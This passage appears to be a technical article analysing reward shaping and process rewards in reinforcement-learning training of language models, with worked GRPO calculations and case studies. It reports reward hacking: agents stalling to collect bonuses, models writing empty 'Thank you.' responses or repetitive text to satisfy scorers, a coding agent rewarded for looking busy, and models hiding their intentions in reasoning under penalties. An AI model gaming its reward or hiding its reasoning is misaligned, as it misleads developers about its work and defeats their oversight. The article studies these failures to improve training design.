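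If the designer fades the bonuses in the reward, the reward still favors extra key pickups for most of the fade. Picking up the key one extra time before leaving loses the robot 0.018 in goal reward but earns it 0.134 in bonuses at full weight, so the direct trip becomes the best policy only when the weight falls below about 0.136. In a linear fade over 1,000 episodes, that happens after about 864 episodes. If the designer instead uses the bonuses only as advice for choosing actions and fades the advice, they stay out of the robot's estimates of goal reward, but the robot may still spend many of those episodes picking up the key repeatedly.

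## Step and tool-use rewards in language-model training

To train a language model by reinforcement learning, developers treat it as an agent. Its state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Its action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or, on a larger scale, the next reasoning step or tool call. The episode ends when the model stops or reaches a limit. An *outcome reward* scores the final result, for example by checking an answer or running a program's tests. A *process reward* scores individual steps.

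Outcome rewards in language-model training can be as sparse as on the robot's grid, so developers add bonuses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists shaping rewards for response length, format, style, grammar and step-by-step progress. A tool-using agent may also earn bonuses for valid tool calls, or for answers that draw on the documents it found. A simple rule can check an answer's format, but judging whether a reasoning step is sound usually takes a second model, either a *process reward model* trained for the purpose or a general model acting as a judge.

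Two features of this setting make it easier for bonuses to accumulate. First, Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. This keeps late rewards from becoming negligible. At γ = 0.999 per token, a reward at the end of a 10,000-token response would be worth less than 0.01% of its full value when measured from the start. But without discounting, only a length limit caps the total bonus. Second, the model's own output determines when a response ends, so the model can collect more bonuses by taking more steps.

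### How GRPO uses a reward

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of attempts, often eight, and each attempt gets a reward. The algorithm then calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the successes have an advantage of about 1.62 and the failures about −0.54. A useless step in a successful attempt gets the same 1.62 as the step that solved the problem.

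If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A bonus changes this, because the attempts now differ in reward even though none succeeded. It also takes complete control of the update, whatever its weight. Suppose the developer adds a bonus F with weight w before calculating the advantage. In a group where every attempt fails, the advantage is

(wF − w × mean of F) / (w × standard deviation of F),

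and w cancels. A weight of 0.001 then pushes the model toward the bonus as hard as a weight of 1. The designer's usual remedy, a smaller weight, does nothing on exactly the prompts where the model has most to learn. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, and these avoid the problem.

### Video-editing agents that ran out of turns

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. Each task was to choose shots, order them, trim them, or finish a cut with sound and transitions. An attempt could last up to 100 turns, and the model could call several tools per turn, for instance to look at frames or measure the audio. The outcome reward was a score from 0 to 1 for the delivered file, with 0 for a missing or invalid file.

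Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn. It gave +1 for new and relevant information, a verified correction, or an edit that advanced the task; 0 for routine file work; and −1 for errors and some kinds of repetition. The process reward was the average of three such scores.

Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of GRPO, each trained for 50 updates. One used only the outcome reward, and another added the process reward with a fixed weight of 0.5. The third kept that weight until update 20, then reduced it to zero by update 30. The table shows the results on 81 tasks from films that the model had not trained on, with four attempts at each task. The figure of 0.46 is inferred from the paper's other scores.

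| Measure | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Fixed process weight | Faded process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Trimming shots | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
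| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Attempts stopped by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising during training while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before committing to a result. It hit a limit in 143 of its 324 test attempts, compared with one attempt for the agent trained on outcomes alone. The fixed-weight agent was also much worse at choosing shots than the untrained model.

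Fading the weight prevented most of this. The agent still looked at about 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the outcome-only agent, but it usually finished. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, agents got worse as their exploration bonus faded. The video-editing agent could already earn some outcome reward on every kind of task, so it probably needed its bonus less by the time the weight faded.

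The evidence that fading helps is weaker than the evidence for the failure. Each version had only one training run, and Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. Nearly all of the overall gain from 0.413 to 0.447 comes from the sound and transitions tasks. On the other three kinds of task, fading gave about the same average score as using no process reward. The failure is much harder to attribute to chance differences between runs, because unfinished attempts rose from one to 143.

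### Whether the editing agent was accumulating bonuses

The agent looks like Parr's circling bicycle. But accumulation in the strict sense requires the agent to get credit now for bonuses it will collect later, and the formula in this study gives no such credit. For attempt i at turn t, the advantage is

outcome advantage of attempt i + λ × (process score − mean score at turn t) / standard deviation at turn t.

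Here λ is the weight of 0.5, and the mean and standard deviation cover the attempts in the group that have a valid score at that turn. Later process scores don't appear, so a tool call that prolongs an attempt and makes ten more bonuses possible gets no credit for them. The process terms at each turn add up to zero across the group, so a group of long attempts gains nothing over a group of short ones. The accumulation inequality, which compares a stream of future bonuses with the goal reward, therefore doesn't apply.

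The agent was also not exploiting a positive reward cycle, at least under the judge's written rules. An unchanged check earned 0, and repeating the same command with the same result three times in a row could earn −1. The agent had to find something new to earn +1, but it could keep doing so because a folder of film clips contains many frames it hasn't looked at yet.

A more likely explanation is that the process term scored finishing lower than inspecting once more. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight attempts inspect new footage and score +1, while the eighth saves its answer and stops, which the judge treats as routine and scores 0. The finishing turn is about 2.47 standard deviations below the mean, so its process term is −1.24 at the weight of 0.5. The finished attempt needs an outcome advantage of more than 1.24 to keep that turn from becoming less likely. The model will therefore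 learn from attempts with average outcomes to put off finishing, even though no turn gets credit for what comes after it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also exaggerates small differences between scores. If one of the three judgments for the finishing turn had been 0 and the other two +1, the turn would have scored 0.67 instead of 0. But as long as the other seven attempts all scored 1, the process term would still be −1.24, so one doubtful judgment would lower it as much as three.

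Doubling the goal reward would help an agent that stalls to accumulate bonuses, but it would change nothing under this mechanism, because GRPO divides the outcome reward by its own standard deviation and the doubling cancels. Reducing λ would help, as would scoring a finished deliverable at least as highly as another look at the footage. Comparing the process scores of finishing turns with those of other turns at the same point would test the explanation directly.

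### Adding up step scores

Language models can also literally accumulate bonuses. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Cheng and colleagues argue that this sum causes much of the reward hacking with process rewards, and propose crediting each step with the lowest score from that step onward.

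One of their examples is a nine-step response to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only discuss how to proceed, and the next six contain an attempted solution with mistakes. The table gives each step's score and its credit under both rules, before any baseline or other correction.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
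| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, training makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including step 4, which had a high score. The whole response earns 2.54, but stopping after the third step would have earned 2.71. Each further thinking step with a score of about 0.9 would add that much to the total, up to the length limit. The sum therefore rewards thinking without ever attempting the problem, and Cheng and colleagues report that models trained this way learned to do that.

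With the minimum, the worst step, step 7, sets the credit for itself and every step before it. Later steps get no credit or blame. Adding more well-rated thinking can't raise the minimum, so the model can't accumulate reward that way. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softer version, which multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T) and adds the results. With their setting of T = 0.1, step 7 gets about 82% of the weight.

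The minimum still leaves some reason to avoid solving the problem. A response that stopped after step 3 would have a minimum of 0.75, far better than −0.70. Leaving out a step can never lower the minimum, so the rule still favors responses that take no risks. But training finds those responses more slowly than it does under the sum, where every failed solution directly reinforces the thinking that came before it. Under the minimum, a failed solution makes that thinking less likely too, and the model learns to stop early only if it happens to produce a response that does.

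The results fit this account. With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum score, the model reached 49.3 without any outcome reward, slightly above the 48.3 of a model rewarded only for correct answers. But around step 270 it too began to exploit the scorer, writing "Thank you." or nothing at all. The 49.3 comes from the best saved version, so it doesn't reflect that later failure.

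Cheng and colleagues blame the empty responses on the scorer, which rates each step without information about whether anything follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical mistake, so it gets a high score. Checking the final answer on about a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and gave the best average, 53.3. Most of that model's lead comes from one small test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% while the models trained on only one kind of reward scored 60%. On the other four tests, the three models' averages differ by less than one point. Combining the two kinds of reward also came first with two other starting models, by two to three points, so it probably helps, though less than 53.3 suggests.

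Even combining process rewards with a check of the final answer can fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. The model had started to produce very long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The answer check marked these as correct and the process scorer didn't penalize the repetition, so within five updates the model learned to repeat itself.

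The choice of baseline caused another failure. In one version, the training code subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from each step's reward. When that average is positive, the subtraction penalizes every step. The model learned to put its entire solution into one very long step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to score.

### A search agent with better-supported wrong answers

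Verma (2026) describes similar trouble with a much smaller budget in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's words match those of the correct answer. The model also earned a bonus when its answer drew on retrieved passages, and received penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and badly formed commands. The total was a weighted sum, so a wrong answer could still earn the bonus and avoid the penalties.

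By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the retrieved text supported about 88% of answers. But the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that a length limit was cutting off answers and doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

In the recorded figures, the agent made about one search per question, and each tool call reduced its reward. This doesn't fit Verma's description of an agent that learned to "search a lot" to collect behavioral rewards. The agent had no search bonuses to collect by looping, and the bonus for supported answers was bounded. A simpler explanation is that the agent ran one search and gave an answer based on whatever came back, whether or not it was right. It would then have given up goal reward for the bonus,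 as the robot did when it detoured through the alcove.

Measurement error may also explain part of the fall in accuracy. Early evaluations in this project used about 36 questions per dataset, too few to measure a change of seven points reliably. Two later evaluations of the project's best model used 500 questions per dataset but gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma had not found the reason. That gap is larger than the fall supposed to show reward hacking. The collapse itself is clearer, but it doesn't show which part of the reward caused it.

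Verma's repair makes the extra rewards depend on the answer:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × A.

A is the weighted sum of the bonus and the penalties, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. A completely wrong answer now earns nothing for being well supported, but a partly correct answer can still earn more than a more accurate one because of its bonus. If A can reach 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 and the full bonus earns 0.81, while an answer with an F1 of 0.7 and no bonus earns 0.70.

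ELLA instead takes bonuses back only after a success, so its bonuses, unlike Verma's, can guide an agent that has never succeeded. Verma acknowledges that on a task where almost every answer is wrong, the repair leaves the agent with no useful reward. The repair also cancels the penalties for wrong answers, so a failing agent can make any number of tool calls.

Removing the extra rewards did not solve the problem. A version trained on F1 alone made excessive tool calls and collapsed by around step 600. The version with the plain weighted sum lasted longer but performed worse than the repaired one. According to Verma, the extra rewards kept the attempts in each group different enough for the model to keep learning.

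### A coding agent with bonuses for activity

Verma also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects, using about 280 tasks from SWE-bench. At first, the only reward was 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The model almost never succeeded, and within 30 steps its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens.

Later versions added rewards for response length, running commands, producing output and changing the code. These rewards, along with changes to the training algorithm, kept a run stable for 146 steps. But only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The agent gained no new ability to fix bugs, and Verma concludes that the bonuses taught it to look busy instead.

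The bonuses certainly rewarded this behavior. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of passing a test, about two thirds of groups of eight would contain no passing attempt. The true share was probably higher, because the successes were concentrated in the same few tasks. In a group with no success, attempts differ in reward only through the bonuses, and under the standard GRPO formula, reducing the bonuses' weight would not change that.

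But there is little sign that the agent learned to exploit the bonuses for activity. Its average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146. If it had been getting better at earning the bonuses, its reward should have risen, unless it was already earning nearly all of them at the start. The flat reward suggests that it learned very little. Verma also lists the model's limited ability and the small number of tasks among the causes, and either could have prevented progress even with a better reward.

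### Why score steps at all

After these failures, a developer might prefer to reward only the final result. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why that may work better than expected. Suppose four of eight attempts begin with the same step, and three of those four succeed. The three successes make the shared step more likely, and the failure makes it less likely. Sullivan and Koller prove that the combined effect is the same as giving the step a process reward of 0.75, the average outcome of the attempts that contain it. Their proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for every token.

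This hidden process reward requires no extra computation and has no judge that the model could mislead. It depends only on outcomes, so it is exactly as trustworthy as the outcome reward. Sullivan and Koller found that attempts at mathematics problems often share their opening tokens. But once an attempt diverges from all the others, every later token gets the same credit. An editing agent that sees different frames in each attempt from the second turn onward will have long stretches of equal credit, and separate step scores can add the most there.

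The video-editing results support that. The sound and transitions tasks were the longest, averaging over 60 turns with outcome-only training, and they were the only ones where even the fixed process weight beat outcome reward alone. The quality of turns was also most mixed on these tasks. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns on them as positive and 36% as negative, while on the other tasks positive turns outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one. When a single attempt contains many turns of both kinds, giving them all the same credit discards much of the information. Zhao and colleagues are rightly cautious about this explanation, since the tasks also differ in other ways.

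Process rewards can also speed up learning. In the mathematics experiments, models trained with the minimum rule matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about 30% as many training steps. That comparison leaves out the compute used to run the scorer and the human labeling it relied on, but the models still needed far fewer attempts.

More detailed feedback doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues also trained their model to imitate, token by token, a copy of the original model that was given extra information. When the copy was given reference answers, the trained model scored 0.277, about the same as before training. When the copy was given another model's suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044. Both methods provided a target for every token, so the problem was the content of the feedback.

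Scoring the written reasoning can also make it misleading. Yang and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues in which heavy penalties for undesirable reasoning led models to hide their intentions behind innocent-looking text. The developer then sees good process scores and can no longer tell from the reasoning that the agent is exploiting its reward. The judge in the video-editing study saw only the model's actions and their results, not its separate reasoning. This reduces the risk, but the agent still overused the actions that scored well.

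### Potential-based rewards for steps

The potential theorem suggests a process reward that a model can't accumulate. Let the potential Φ be an estimate of the chance that a partial response will end in success, and reward each step with the change in Φ. Suppose Φ is 0.2 after the prompt, then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after three steps. The steps earn 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. When the response ends, Φ drops to zero, so the model loses 0.9. The total is −0.2, as it would be for any other response to the same prompt.

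Extra thinking that leaves the chance unchanged earns nothing. The deduction at the end also protects against a poor scorer. If the scorer wrongly gives "Thank you." a 95% chance of success, the model gains 0.75 for writing it and then loses 0.95 for stopping there, for a total of −0.2 again. For a coding agent, Φ could depend on the share of tests that pass, so the agent would gain nothing by breaking a test and then repairing it. Verma advises rewarding an agent that fills in web forms for correct entries rather than for clicks. This is partly similar, because it ties the reward to the state of the form.

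Whether such a reward helps depends on how the training code assigns credit. If GRPO adds up the rewards in each response before comparing responses, every response to a prompt gets the same −0.2. Subtracting the group mean removes that amount, so the bonus has no effect.

If the code instead credits each step with all the rewards from that point on, a step taken when the chance of success was Φ gets a credit of R − Φ, where R is the outcome reward. In the example, the first step of a successful response would get 0.8, because the chance of success was 0.2 beforehand, while a final step that turned a 90% chance into a success would get 0.1. If the response failed, the steps taken after the chance reached 90% would get most of the blame. This method provides the detailed credit that outcome-only GRPO lacks, without changing the best policy.

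Crediting each turn only with its own score, as in the video-editing study, would break the guarantee. The earlier turns would get the gains, and the turn that ended the attempt would get the whole deduction of 0.9. An agent trained this way could learn to avoid finishing, which was the original problem. Dividing each turn's score by a different standard deviation would also stop the rewards from canceling.

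Estimating Φ well takes a lot of compute. One method has the model finish the task several times from each point and counts the successes. For a 60-turn editing attempt, eight completions from every turn would take about 14,400 turns, 240 times the length of the attempt itself. A trained scorer needs less compute, but a bad one can slow learning.

None of the training runs described above used potential-based step rewards, so their results are not evidence for or against such rewards. A fair test would repeat the fixed-weight video-editing run with changes in estimated success as the process reward, credit each turn with the rewards that follow, and check whether the agent still delivers its files.
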